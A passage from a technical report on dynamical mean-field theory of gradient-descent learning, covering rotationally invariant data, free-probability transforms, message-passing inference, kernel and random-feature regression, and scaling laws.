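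The limit on dependence between the inputs is the most serious restriction for real data. The theorems can handle correlations through $\Sigma$, at least for Gaussian inputs, but uncorrelated inputs can still be dependent. For instance, suppose each example is a Gaussian vector with independent entries, multiplied by its own random scale $s_i$ with $\langle s_i^2\rangle=1$. Every entry has mean 0 and variance $1/d$, and no two are correlated. But the student's signal on a fresh example is a Gaussian times $s_i$, which is not Gaussian, and the predicted errors change. This case is easy to fix by treating $s_i$ as part of the example's noise and keeping the independent Gaussian vector as the data.

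For other kinds of dependence there is no such trick. If all $d$ inputs are functions of a few hidden variables, a weighted sum of them need not be close to Gaussian, however large $d$ is. Images may well be closer to this case than to independent entries, because neighbouring pixels depend on the same few objects. Progress is possible when the dependence has a symmetry that one can average over. The best-studied example is a data matrix whose singular vectors form random rotation matrices.

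## What if the data matrix is only rotationally invariant?

Any data matrix with $n$ rows and $d$ columns has a singular value decomposition

$$X = O\,S\,V^\top .$$

The matrices $O$ ($n\times n$) and $V$ ($d\times d$) are orthogonal, and $S$ is zero except for the singular values on its diagonal. If the entries of $X$ are independent Gaussians, $O$ and $V$ are uniformly random rotations (Haar matrices), and the eigenvalues of $X^\top X/\alpha$ follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. A rotationally invariant ensemble keeps the random rotations but allows any singular values. One can still derive an effective process by averaging over the rotations instead of over independent entries.

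### One-sided and two-sided invariance

Fan (2020), in *Approximate Message Passing Algorithms for Rotationally Invariant Matrices*, calls $X$ bi-rotationally invariant if multiplying it by any fixed orthogonal matrix on either side leaves its distribution unchanged. This two-sided invariance is equivalent to $O$ and $V$ being Haar matrices that are independent of each other and of $S$. One-sided invariance requires only one of $O$ and $V$ to be Haar and independent of the other factors. If it is $V$, the principal directions of the inputs (the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$) are random. If it is $O$, the eigenvectors of $XX^\top$, the matrix of inner products between examples, are random.

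The theory needs rotational invariance on a given side only if the problem treats components on that side one at a time. A non-quadratic loss acts on each example separately, which singles out the coordinate axes in the space of examples, so the theory needs a random $O$. A teacher with mostly zero weights singles out the axes in weight space, so the theory needs a random $V$. Independent Gaussian weights and Gaussian noise have the same distribution in every rotated coordinate system, so they require neither. Independent examples with Gaussian inputs always satisfy the condition on $O$, even if the components of each input are correlated.

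Assuming only rotational invariance allows any choice of spectrum and some dependence between the entries. For instance, any two entries of a matrix with orthogonal columns are nearly independent, but the columns as a whole satisfy exact constraints.

Rotational invariance makes the singular vectors random directions, unrelated to the teacher or to the input coordinates. A fixed teacher has a squared overlap of about $1/d$ of its squared length with every column of $V$, whether the corresponding singular value is large or small. Suppose half of the eigenvalues of $X^\top X/\alpha$ are 0.5 and half are 1.5, and there is no label noise. At $t=1$ gradient flow has reduced the average squared weight error from 1 to $(e^{-1}+e^{-3})/2\approx0.21$. The error would be 0.05 if the teacher lay entirely in the strong directions (eigenvalue 1.5), and 0.37 if it lay entirely in the weak ones (eigenvalue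 0.5). Rotational invariance rules out both cases, although real labels may well depend more on the strong directions of the data. It also rules out singular vectors concentrated on a few coordinates, which arise when a small group of inputs vary together while the others vary independently.

### What the spectrum does to a learning curve

For linear regression, the earlier formula gives the excess error $C(t,t)$ as an average over the eigenvalue density $\rho$ of $X^\top X/\alpha$. With a random $V$ and independent label noise, this formula holds for any $\rho$, not only the Marchenko–Pastur law.

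Data with orthogonal rows or columns are the extreme case. With more examples than parameters, all eigenvalues equal 1. With fewer, a share $\alpha$ of them equals $1/\alpha$ and the rest are zero. The final excess error is then $1-\alpha+\alpha\sigma^2$ below $\alpha=1$ and $\sigma^2/\alpha$ above it. For $\sigma^2=0.1$ this gives:

| Examples per parameter, $\alpha$ | Independent entries | Orthogonal rows or columns |
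|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 1 | diverges | 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The double-descent peak has disappeared, so having as many examples as parameters is not enough to cause it. There must also be eigenvalues close to zero.

The comparison depends on how new examples are distributed. Exactly orthogonal examples cannot be independent draws from one distribution, so the training set no longer determines what new examples look like. The table assumes that new inputs are again independent with variance $1/d$. If instead all examples, including new ones, share a covariance matrix with randomly rotated eigenvectors, errors along its high-variance directions contribute more to the test error, and $C(t,t)$ alone does not determine that error.

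### Averaging over rotations

When the entries of $X$ are independent, the average over $X$ splits into one factor per entry. It doesn't split this way if $X$ is only rotationally invariant. But a random rotation preserves only lengths and angles, so the averaged path integral can depend on the trajectories only through their inner products, which are the order parameters.

The simplest case shows how the spectrum enters. Let $J=VDV^\top$ be a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix with eigenvalue density $\rho$, and let $u$ be a fixed vector with $|u|^2=d$. We want the average of $e^{\theta\,u^\top Ju/2}$ over the rotation $V$. The rotated vector $V^\top u$ points in a uniformly random direction, so one can integrate over all vectors of length $\sqrt d$. A delta function enforces the length, and its Fourier integral introduces an auxiliary variable $\zeta$. The remaining integral is Gaussian, and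 for large $d$ the saddle point in $\zeta$ gives

$$\frac2d\ln\big\langle e^{\theta u^\top Ju/2}\big\rangle=\zeta-1-\int\rho(\lambda)\ln(\zeta-\theta\lambda)\,d\lambda,\qquad \int\frac{\rho(\lambda)}{\zeta-\theta\lambda}\,d\lambda=1 .$$

In terms of the function $G(z)=\int\rho(\lambda)/(z-\lambda)\,d\lambda$, the second equation says that $G(\zeta/\theta)=\theta$. Differentiating the first with respect to $\theta$ then gives

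$$\int\frac{\rho(\lambda)\,\lambda}{\zeta-\theta\lambda}\,d\lambda=\frac{\zeta-1}{\theta}=G^{-1}(\theta)-\frac1\theta\equiv r(\theta).$$

The function $r$ is known as the R-transform, written here in lower case to keep it apart from the response function. Its power series is

$$r(\omega)=c_1+c_2\,\omega+c_3\,\omega^2+\dots,$$

and the coefficients $c_n$ are the free cumulants of the spectrum. The first two are its mean and variance. Fan notes that the fourth, $c_4$, is the first to differ from the ordinary cumulants of probability theory.

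In a path integral over $T$ time steps, a matrix $Q$ of rank at most $2T$, built from the variables and their response fields, takes the place of the single vector. Çakmak and Opper (2020), in *Analysis of Bayesian Inference Algorithms by the Dynamical Functional Approach*, use the large-$d$ form of the Itzykson–Zuber integral, which extends the calculation above to this case:

$$\Big\langle e^{\frac d2\mathrm{Tr}\,JQ}\Big\rangle\approx\exp\Big\{\frac d2\sum_{n\ge1}\frac{c_n}{n}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,Q^n\Big\}.$$

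For a symmetric Gaussian matrix with mean zero, only $c_2$ is non-zero and the exponent is quadratic in $Q$. Other spectra add higher powers of $Q$, which contain only products of the same two-time functions as before, so the saddle-point argument still applies.

### Memory over many steps

Consider a system in which each variable computes a signal $u(t)=Jm(t)$, and $m(t)$ is any component-by-component function of earlier signals. Çakmak, Opper and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamical Functional Theory for Compressed Sensing*, derived its effective process. Without the terms for the hidden signal in their problem, it reads

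$$u(t)=\phi(t)+\sum_{t'\le t}K(t,t')\,m(t'),\qquad K=r(R)=c_1+c_2R+c_3R^2+\dots$$

Here $R$ is the table of responses $R(t,t')=\langle\partial m(t)/\partial\phi(t')\rangle$, and its powers are matrix powers. The noise $\phi$ is Gaussian with covariance

$$\langle\phi(t)\phi(t')\rangle=\Big[\sum_{n\ge2}c_n\sum_{k=0}^{n-2}R^k\,C\,(R^\top)^{n-2-k}\Big](t,t'),$$

where $C(t,t')=\langle m(t)m(t')\rangle$. By causality, $R(t,t')$ vanishes unless $t'$ is earlier than $t$, so all powers of $R$ from the $T$-th on are zero and the series ends.

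Higher powers correspond to longer feedback loops. When the couplings have mean zero, the $c_2$ term describes feedback from variable $i$ to variable $j$ and straight back, and the $c_3$ term describes feedback around a triangle, from $i$ to $j$ to $k$ and back to $i$. The product $J_{ij}J_{jk}J_{ki}$ averages to zero for Gaussian couplings and to about $c_3/d^2$ for a general rotationally invariant matrix. This average is tiny, but about $d^2$ triangles pass through each variable, so their sum is of order one. Feedback that passes through more variables takes more time steps to return, so the higher cumulants connect times that are further apart.

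Linear regression offers a check. Take $J=-X^\top X/\alpha$, the matrix that drives the weight errors. Its function $G$, evaluated at $p$, is the transformed response $\tilde R(p)$ of the weights. The definition of the R-transform therefore says

$$p\,\tilde R=1+r(\tilde R)\,\tilde R ,$$

which is the response equation of a weight whose memory kernel is $r(\tilde R)$. For independent entries, $r(\omega)=-1/(1+\omega/\alpha)$, and $r(\tilde R)$ equals $-\tilde R_\Delta$. So the residual response $R_\Delta$, which entered the weight equation as its memory kernel, comes from the R-transform of the Marchenko–Pastur law. The free cumulants of $X^\top X/\alpha$ at $\alpha=0.5$ show how much another spectrum changes it:

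| Data at $\alpha=0.5$ | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_3$ | $c_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent entries | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Orthogonal rows | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With orthogonal columns and $\alpha\ge1$, only $c_1$ is nonzero. The memory vanishes, and each weight error decays as $e^{-t}$ apart from the effect of label noise.

### Rectangular matrices

When the path integral contains $X$ itself rather than $X^\top X$ or $XX^\top$, one has to average over both $O$ and $V$. *A Dynamical Mean-Field Theory for Learning in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, also by Çakmak and Opper, does this with a result called the rectangular spherical integral. A restricted Boltzmann machine consists of $N_1$ visible and $N_2$ hidden two-valued units, and a coupling matrix $W$ connects the two groups. Let $\gamma=N_2/N_1$ be the matrix's aspect ratio, and let $g/N_1$ be the variance of its entries. For any fixed $N_2\times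 N_1$ matrix $Q$ of low rank,

$$\frac1{N_1}\ln\Big\langle e^{\sqrt{N_1N_2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,QW}\Big\rangle\;\to\;\frac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\,I(QQ^\top),$$

and the function $I$ contains everything that matters about the singular values. For independent entries it is linear:

$$I(x)=\gamma g\,x .$$

If the columns of $W$ are orthogonal with squared length $g$, it is

$$I(x)=\sqrt{1+4\gamma gx}-\ln\!\big(1+\sqrt{1+4\gamma gx}\big)+\ln2-1=\gamma gx-\tfrac12(\gamma gx)^2+\tfrac23(\gamma gx)^3-\dots$$

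The two agree to first order because the columns have the same length on average. The higher terms come from loops of four or more couplings that alternate between visible and hidden units.

The derivative $I'(x)$ sets the strength of the echo. It is constant for independent entries, but for orthogonal columns it is $2\gamma g/(1+\sqrt{1+4\gamma gx})$, which falls as $x$ grows and reaches 62% of the independent-entry value at $\gamma gx=1$. In the regression problem, examples replace visible units, weights replace hidden units, and $\gamma g$ equals 1 for the data matrix. Independent entries then give $I(x)=x$, which reproduces the Gaussian average from the original derivation.

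### Inference with fixed couplings

Opper, Çakmak and Winther developed most of this machinery to analyse inference algorithms, which estimate unknown variables while the couplings between them stay fixed. None of their papers analyses a model whose weights change by gradient descent.

The series began with *A Theory of Solving TAP Equations for Ising Models* (2015). An Ising model is a large set of $\pm1$ variables, called spins, with random pairwise couplings $J$. The TAP equations, named after Thouless, Anderson and Palmer, approximate the average value $m_i$ of each spin:

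$$m_i=\tanh\Big(h_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}m_j-r(\chi)\,m_i\Big),\qquad \chi=\frac1N\sum_i\big(1-m_i^2\big).$$

Here $h_i$ is an external field and $N$ is the number of spins. The last term in the bracket removes the influence a spin exerts on itself through the other spins. Physicists first derived this correction for Gaussian couplings and later extended it to all rotationally invariant ones, as *Understanding the dynamics of message passing algorithms* (2020) recounts.

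Solving the equations by simple iteration creates the memory terms described above, which make the signals non-Gaussian and explicit calculation very hard. The inference papers avoid this by changing the algorithm. In compressed sensing, which is the regression problem of this report with a sparse teacher and fewer measurements than unknowns, Çakmak and colleagues added correction terms that cancel all the memory except that of the previous step. The standard algorithm, AMP, assumes that the measurement matrix has independent entries, but in practice the matrix is often a random set of rows from a cosine transform, which are orthogonal. For independent Gaussian entries, the new algorithm reduces to AMP. The paper derives the theory but reports no simulations.

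Çakmak and Opper (2019), in *Memory-free dynamics for the TAP equations of Ising models*, then found an iteration for Ising models with no memory. Their later work on Bayesian inference explains why such a design works. The algorithm repeats $u(t)=A\,f(u(t-1))$, where $A$ is a fixed rotationally invariant matrix with zero trace and $f$ is a function whose slope averages to zero over the variables. A perturbation several steps back affects the current state through an alternating product of $A$ and diagonal matrices of slopes. In a large system the random rotation makes the two kinds of matrix asymptotically free, which implies that the normalised trace of such a product vanishes. The average response is therefore zero, $u(t)$ stays Gaussian, and a simple recursion gives its covariance at any two times. In gradient descent the loss fixes the update, so it can't be designed this way and the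 memory remains.

The Bayesian paper tested its theory on a noisy perceptron with 10,000 weights and 20,000 examples with independent Gaussian inputs, using a single random dataset. The predicted two-time covariances and convergence rate matched the simulation closely. A second test used 8,192 weights and a data matrix built from a Hadamard matrix, a fixed pattern of $+1$ and $-1$ entries, with randomly permuted and sign-flipped rows. This matrix is not rotationally invariant and contains far less randomness, but the agreement was again excellent. This suggests that the theory may hold even when the rotation is much less random than assumed. The test is weaker evidence about real data, because the perceptron's true weights were independent Gaussians and so could not align with the strong directions of the data. Çakmak and Opper leave open which kinds of real data the assumption of rotational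 invariance is reasonable for.

For the Boltzmann machine, the simulations used 10,000 visible and 5,000 hidden units, again with single random matrices. The predictions agreed excellently with the simulations at finite times, away from the point where the algorithm stops converging. With the external fields used, that point is $g=7.9$ for independent entries and $g=29.4$ for orthogonal columns. Near it, the predictions became inaccurate at long times for independent entries but were more accurate for orthogonal columns. Çakmak and Opper attribute the difference to the spectrum, which is fixed for orthogonal columns but varies from one random matrix to the next for independent entries.

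Çakmak, Lu and Opper (2022), in *Analysis of Random Sequential Message Passing Algorithms for Approximate Inference*, extended the analysis to updates of a random subset of variables and to a student that assumes the wrong noise model. The effective process still has no memory, but with the wrong noise model the algorithm no longer always converges. The convergence boundary they derive coincides with the de Almeida–Thouless line, where the simplest replica solution becomes unstable.

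These derivations are not proofs, but Fan proved the central formulas for both symmetric and rectangular matrices. Fan's version of AMP subtracts a multiple of every earlier iterate, with coefficients that depend on the free cumulants. Outside the Gaussian case, these corrections are necessary even if each update uses only the latest iterate. The theorem gives the joint Gaussian limit of the corrected iterates for any fixed number of steps. Fan also expects these algorithms to work for a much larger class of matrices than algorithms designed for Gaussian data do.

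### Linear flows driven by products

Bordelon and Pehlevan apply rotational averages to dynamics that are closer to training. They study $dh/dt=-Mh$, where $M$ combines two symmetric matrices $A$ and $B$ with known spectra and a random rotation $O$ between them. There are two ways to order the factors:

$$M=OBO^\top A\qquad\text{or}\qquad M=A^{1/2}\,OBO^\top A^{1/2}.$$

Both have the same eigenvalues and therefore the same response function. Their correlation functions differ because the second is symmetric and the first generally is not.

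A two-dimensional example shows why. Let $A$ project onto the horizontal axis and let $P=OBO^\top$ project onto a line at 60 degrees to it. Both orderings have eigenvalues $1/4$ and 0. Start from $h=(1,0)$. Under the symmetric ordering, $h$ moves along the horizontal axis and shrinks to zero. Under $M=PA$, $h$ moves parallel to the tilted line and stops when its horizontal part is zero, at $(0,-\sqrt3)$. Its squared length grows from 1 to 3, although no eigenvalue is negative.

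In high dimensions, suppose $A$ and $B$ are projections whose ranks are fractions $a$ and $b$ of the dimension, and the starting vector is random with average squared entry 1. Bordelon and Pehlevan find the final average squared entry:

$$C(\infty,\infty)=\begin{cases}|a-b|+\dfrac{m(1-m)}{|a-b|},\quad m=\max(a,b), & M=OBO^\top A,\\[3mm]1-\min(a,b), & M=A^{1/2}OBO^\top A^{1/2}.\end{cases}$$

For $a=0.5$ and $b=0.25$, the final squared norm is 1.25 for the product $OBO^\top A$ and 0.75 for the symmetric version. Both have the same spectrum, with three quarters of the eigenvalues at zero and the rest between 0.07 and 0.93. The printed formula for the band edges lacks a factor of 2 in front of the square root. The value 1.25 follows from $1-2b+b\,\langle1/\lambda\rangle$, where the average is over the non-zero eigenvalues, a fraction $b$ of the total, and equals $(1-b)/(a-b)=3$. As $a$ approaches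 $b$, some of these eigenvalues approach zero and the final squared norm for $OBO^\top A$ diverges. At $a=b$, the squared norm under $OBO^\top A$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt t$ even without label noise, while the symmetric flow stays bounded.

The random-feature models of the next section have the non-symmetric form, with one factor from the random features and the other from the data.

### Response functions and the S-transform

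The response of a product has a compact formula that links DMFT to random matrix theory. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's solution, the component of $h$ along an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $a_k$ obeys

$$\frac{dh_k}{dt}=-a_k\int_0^t\Psi(t-t')\,h_k(t')\,dt'+\text{noise}.$$

The kernel $\Psi$ contains the effect of the rotated matrix $B$. To compute it, define the function

$$f_B(\kappa)=\int\frac{\rho_B(\lambda)\,\lambda}{\kappa+\lambda}\,d\lambda ,$$

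which falls from the fraction of non-zero eigenvalues to zero as $\kappa$ grows, and let $\kappa_B(f)$ be its inverse. The S-transform of $B$ is

$$s_B(f)=\frac{1-f}{f\,\kappa_B(f)} .$$

Its main property is that S-transforms multiply: $s_M=s_A\,s_B$ when a random rotation separates $A$ and $B$. Combining this definition with Bordelon and Pehlevan's saddle-point equations gives

$$\tilde\Psi(p)=\frac{1}{s_B(f)},\qquad f=1-p\,\tilde R(p).$$

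The memory kernel is therefore the reciprocal of an S-transform, evaluated at a point that the response function itself determines. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues, 2025) also interprets the S-transform as a response function. Linear regression is the case $A=I$ and $B=X^\top X/\alpha$. With independent entries, $1/s_B(f)=1-f/\alpha$, and inserting $f$ gives $\tilde R_\Delta$, the response of a training residual. So when $A$ is the identity, the R-transform and the S-transform give the same kernel. For a general $A$, the S-transform is more convenient because it handles the two factors separately.

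### Non-linear training

No published work appears to have worked out DMFT for non-linear weight training on rotationally invariant data. The existing theorems for gradient descent, such as that of Gerbelot and colleagues, assume independent entries. The inference papers keep the couplings fixed, and the flows above are linear. *A Dynamical Mean-Field Theory for Learning in Restricted Boltzmann Machines* leaves open the training problem, in which the couplings evolve, and the question of whether random singular vectors describe machines trained on real data well enough.

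The closest result concerns in-context learning, where a trained model solves a new task from a few examples in its input, without changing its weights. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) considers regression tasks whose input covariance has a fixed spectrum but a new random rotation each time. The model's layers in effect run gradient descent on the examples, preconditioned by a learned matrix $\Gamma$. Because the tasks have no preferred direction, the averaged training gradient is a multiple of the identity whenever $\Gamma$ is. Training from $\Gamma=0$ therefore keeps $\Gamma=\gamma(t)I$ and reduces to gradient flow on the single number $\gamma(t)$. The weight dynamics are non-linear, but they need no two-time functions because the training objective already averages over the rotation.

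For one class of models the missing step looks short. Suppose the prediction is $u=Xw$, the loss $\ell$ is not quadratic and training starts from $w=0$. Multiplying gradient flow by $X$ gives an equation for the predictions alone:

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-\frac1\alpha\,XX^\top\,\ell'(u).$$

If the labels are random and independent of $X$, this has the form that Çakmak and colleagues analysed, with $J=-XX^\top/\alpha$ and with $\ell'(u)$ in the role of $m$. In continuous time their formula becomes

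$$\frac{du}{dt}=\phi(t)+\int_0^tK(t,t')\,\ell'\big(u(t')\big)\,dt',\qquad K=r(R),\qquad R(t,t')=\Big\langle\frac{\delta\,\ell'(u(t))}{\delta\phi(t')}\Big\rangle .$$

This requires only that $O$ be random. The spectrum of $XX^\top$ enters through $r$, which is $r(\omega)=-1/[\alpha(1+\omega)]$ for independent entries. The signal is not Gaussian, so one would have to solve the equation by sampling trajectories, as for the perceptron. A teacher with Gaussian weights makes the labels depend on $X$, but Çakmak and Opper worked out the rotation average for this case in their Bayesian analysis.

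A proof in discrete time may also be close. For independent entries, Celentano and colleagues obtained the limit of gradient descent by writing gradient descent as a message-passing algorithm and adding back the memory terms that message passing subtracts. Fan's theorem allows updates that depend on all earlier iterates, as this construction requires. Someone would still have to write out the argument, solve the equations for a loss such as the logistic loss, and compare the result with simulations.

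## What do the equations predict for kernel, random-feature and deep linear models?

Regression on independent inputs leaves out the fact that real inputs vary strongly in a few directions and barely at all in most others, and that real networks pass their inputs through layers of weights before the final linear step. DMFT can include both features. As long as the output stays linear in the inputs, the effective processes stay Gaussian, and much of the solution can still be worked out by hand.

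### One process for each direction

Suppose that input coordinate $k$ has variance $\lambda_k$. A change of coordinates makes any covariance matrix diagonal, so the $\lambda_k$ are its eigenvalues and each $k$ is an eigendirection. The setting also covers kernel methods, which turn each input into a long, often infinite, list of fixed features and fit a linear function of them. The $\lambda_k$ are then the variances of the features.

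With infinitely many directions the ratio $n/d$ loses its meaning, so this part drops the factor $1/d$ from the inputs and the test error. The test error becomes $\sum_k\lambda_kh_k^2+\sigma^2$, and gradient flow becomes $dh/dt=-\frac1nX^\top\Delta$. Bordelon and Pehlevan obtain one effective process per direction and one for a typical training example:

$$\frac{dh_k}{dt}=-\lambda_k\int_0^tR_\Delta(t,s)\,h_k(s)\,ds+\xi_k(t),\qquad \langle\xi_k(t)\xi_k(t')\rangle=\frac{\lambda_k}{n}\,C_\Delta(t,t'),$$

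$$\Delta(t)=z(t)+\varepsilon-\frac1n\int_0^t\sum_k\lambda_kR_k(t,s)\,\Delta(s)\,ds,\qquad \langle z(t)z(t')\rangle=C(t,t')=\sum_k\lambda_k\langle h_k(t)h_k(t')\rangle .$$

Here $R_k$ is the response of direction $k$ to a perturbation along that same direction. Setting every $\lambda_k$ to $1/d$ and measuring time in units of $d$ recovers the earlier equations.

The noises $\xi_k$ are independent, so the directions influence each other only through $R_\Delta$ and $C_\Delta$, which they share. The responses again follow from a Fourier transform:

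$$\tilde R_k(p)=\frac{1}{p+\lambda_k\tilde R_\Delta(p)},\qquad \frac{1}{\tilde R_\Delta(p)}=1+\frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k\tilde R_k(p).$$

With unlimited data, $\tilde R_\Delta=1$ and the error along direction $k$ decays at the single rate $\lambda_k$. With finite data, the error along each direction decays at a range of rates, which narrows as $n$ grows.

The final error has a compact form. Let $s_k$ be the fraction of the teacher's weight in direction $k$ that the average student has learned by the end of training. Then

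$$s_k=\frac{\lambda_kr}{1+\lambda_kr},\qquad \sum_ks_k=n,\qquad E_{\text{test}}=\frac{1}{1-\Gamma}\Big[\sum_k\lambda_k(w_k^*)^2(1-s_k)^2+\sigma^2\Big],\qquad \Gamma=\frac1n\sum_ks_k^2 .$$

The condition $\sum_ks_k=n$ determines $r$. The model therefore learns the equivalent of $n$ directions in total, and it learns those with large variance more fully. The sum inside the brackets is the bias, and the factor $1/(1-\Gamma)$ adds the variance. With equal eigenvalues the formula reduces to the isotropic result, $1-\alpha+\sigma^2/(1-\alpha)$ for $\alpha<1$.

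When the number of directions is infinite, the equations are no longer exact, although they become more accurate as $n$ grows. They also treat a kernel's features as independent Gaussians, which is an approximation because the features are all functions of the same input. Atanasov and colleagues cite earlier work in which the Gaussian approximation still gave reasonable learning curves for non-Gaussian features.

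### Learning in stages

Kernels often have large groups of equal eigenvalues. For $D$-dimensional inputs whose distribution is the same in every direction, a kernel that depends only on inner products has about $D$ linear features, about $D^2/2$ quadratic ones, and on the order of $D^k$ features of degree $k$. The features of degree $k$ all have the same variance, of order $D^{-k}$.

A simplified example shows what follows. Take 100 directions with variance 0.01 and 10,000 directions with variance 0.0001, so that both groups have the same total variance. Let the teacher put half of its signal into each group. The formula above gives the final test error:

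| Examples $n$ | Learned, strong group | Learned, weak group | Test error, no label noise | Test error, $\sigma^2=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.05% | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 38% | 0.6% | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 9% | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 3,000 | 98% | 29% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99% | 0.005 | 10.1 |

The student learns the strong group with a few hundred examples but needs thousands for the weak one. It also learns the strong group earlier in training. With unlimited data the error is $\frac12e^{-0.02t}+\frac12e^{-0.0002t}$, so it halves within a few hundred time units and then stays nearly flat until $t$ reaches the thousands.

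The last column shows the double-descent peak where $n$ approaches 10,100, the total number of directions. There is no peak at $n=100$, although the number of examples then equals the number of directions in the strong group. The weak group prevents it by letting the student fit the labels with many small weights, which works like weight decay on the strong group. If the weak group had much less variance, a peak would appear at $n=100$ too.

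Bordelon and Pehlevan make this exact by letting $D$ go to infinity while $n$ and $t$ grow in proportion to $D^k$. In this limit the student has already learned every degree below $k$ and is learning degree $k$. It can't yet learn the teacher's higher-degree signal, which has the same effect as label noise. Within each stage the error can rise again if training lasts too long, so each stage has its own best stopping time. Atanasov and colleagues use the same equivalence in reverse, replacing label noise in their equations with a teacher signal along one extra direction whose variance goes to zero.

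### Power laws in time and data

The eigenvalues of natural data often decay smoothly, roughly as a power law. Suppose $\lambda_k\propto k^{-\nu}$ with $\nu>1$, and the teacher's total signal in the directions beyond $k$ is proportional to $k^{-\nu\chi}$. When $\nu$ is large, the data are close to low-dimensional, and when $\chi$ is large, the task is easy because most of the signal is in the leading directions.

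At time $t$ the student has learned the directions with $\lambda_kt>1$, which are those up to $k\approx t^{1/\nu}$. The remaining signal is $t^{-\chi}$. With $n$ examples it can learn about $n$ directions, however long it trains, which leaves $n^{-\nu\chi}$. Bordelon and Pehlevan combine the two into

$$E_{\text{test}}(t,n)\approx c_t\,t^{-\chi}+c_n\,n^{-\nu\chi}.$$

Hoffmann and colleagues used a sum of powers of this kind in their 2022 "Chinchilla" study of how the loss of language models depends on model size and data. Such relations are called neural scaling laws. Here the two terms are equal when $t\propto n^\nu$, so the training time needed to get most of the benefit from a dataset grows faster than the dataset. For $\nu=1.5$, ten times as many examples take about 32 times as long. For very easy tasks, with $\chi>2$, the second exponent stays at $2\nu$ because the remaining error in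 the leading directions dominates.

For a power-law spectrum, the sum defining $\Gamma$ tends to $1-1/\nu$, so the final error is $\nu$ times the sum of the bias and $\sigma^2$. Even with unlimited data, a student trained to the end on noisy labels therefore has error $\nu\sigma^2$, which for $\nu=1.5$ is 50% above the best possible error $\sigma^2$. To do better, it has to stop early or use weight decay.

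Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, study how the best stopping time depends on the noise. The noise is thermal, meaning that every weight receives independent random kicks during training, with variance $2T$ per unit time. The teacher weights are random with equal variance, which fixes $\chi=1-1/\nu$. Despite the title, the student and the teacher use the same features, so the model lacks the frozen random layer of the next subsection. Kramp and colleagues average over the data directly, without introducing the residuals as separate variables, and need only two order parameters, $C$ and one averaged response. The memory kernel is again $R_\Delta$. They stress that it couples the directions, so that those the student learns slowly also slow down all the others.

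Two terms compete. The bias falls as $t^{-\chi}$. Each direction that the student has learned picks up thermal noise that adds about $T$ to the test error, and about $t^{1/\nu}$ directions are learned by time $t$, so the variance grows as $T\,t^{1/\nu}$. The sum is smallest at

$$t^*=\frac{\chi}{2T},$$

where the error is proportional to $T^\chi$. Kramp and colleagues define the loss as a sum over examples instead of an average. In their units the best stopping time depends only on $\chi$ and the noise strength, not on $n$ or $d$. In the units used here their $T$ is proportional to $1/n$, so more data act like a lower temperature and the best time grows in proportion to $n$.

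They tested the formula for $t^*$ with 100 examples, 100 directions and $\nu=1.5$, averaging over 5,000 datasets, and the simulated stopping times followed its predictions. However, the formula neglects the randomness of the data and assumes that thermal noise dominates. Finite-size corrections to the error at $t^*$ were noticeable even with 1,000 directions. In their simulations, stronger weight decay hardly changed the position or depth of the error's minimum, but it limited how far the error rose afterwards.

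The same counting gives an estimate for label noise. Each learned direction adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the test error, and this term takes the place of $T$. For $\nu=1.5$, the best excess error then falls as $n^{-1/3}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for a student trained to the end without noise.

### A frozen layer of random features

Now return to inputs with equal variance $1/d$ and the earlier unit of time, and let a fixed random matrix $F$ with $m$ rows and $d$ columns transform each input $x$ into $m$ features $Fx$. Its entries are independent Gaussians with variance $1/m$. The student trains only the weights $v$ on these features, so its prediction is $v\cdot Fx$ and its effective weights are $w=F^\top v$. This is the simplest model in which the number of trained parameters can differ from the number of inputs. Let $\kappa=m/d$ be the width ratio (earlier sections used $\kappa$ for weight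 decay). Without label noise, gradient flow on $v$ gives

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=-\big(F^\top F\big)\Big(\frac1\alpha X^\top X\Big)h .$$

Each bracket is symmetric, but their product generally is not, so the test error can grow, as it could for the rotated products of the previous section. The training error can only fall. For the test error, the derivative of $|h|^2$ contains the inner product of $F^\top Fh$ and $X^\top Xh$, which can be negative. If either $m$ or $n$ becomes much larger than $d$, the corresponding bracket approaches the identity and the test error falls steadily again.

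The effect is present early in training. Expanding for short times gives

$$C(t,t)=1-2t+\Big(2+\frac2\alpha+\frac2\kappa+\frac{1}{\alpha\kappa}\Big)t^2+\dots$$

The symmetric product with the same eigenvalues would lack the term $1/(\alpha\kappa)$.

Bordelon and Pehlevan derive the full solution by splitting the product into four steps, each linear in one random matrix, which gives an effective process for each step. The response $R$ of a weight error obeys a cubic equation instead of a quadratic one:

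$$\tilde R=\frac{1}{p+\tilde R_X\tilde R_F},\qquad \tilde R_X=1-\frac{1-p\tilde R}{\alpha},\qquad \tilde R_F=1-\frac{1-p\tilde R}{\kappa}.$$

$\tilde R_X$ is the response of a training residual, as before, and $\tilde R_F$ is its counterpart for a random feature. The final error is

$$C(\infty,\infty)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha/\kappa} & \alpha<\kappa,\ \alpha<1,\\[3mm]\dfrac{1-\kappa}{1-\kappa/\alpha} & \kappa<\alpha,\ \kappa<1,\end{cases}$$

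and zero if both ratios exceed 1. Exchanging $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ leaves it unchanged, so too few features do the same damage as too few examples. For half as many examples as inputs ($\alpha=0.5$):

| Width ratio $\kappa$ | Bias | Variance | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 2.64 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | diverges | diverges |
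| 0.6 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| very large | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

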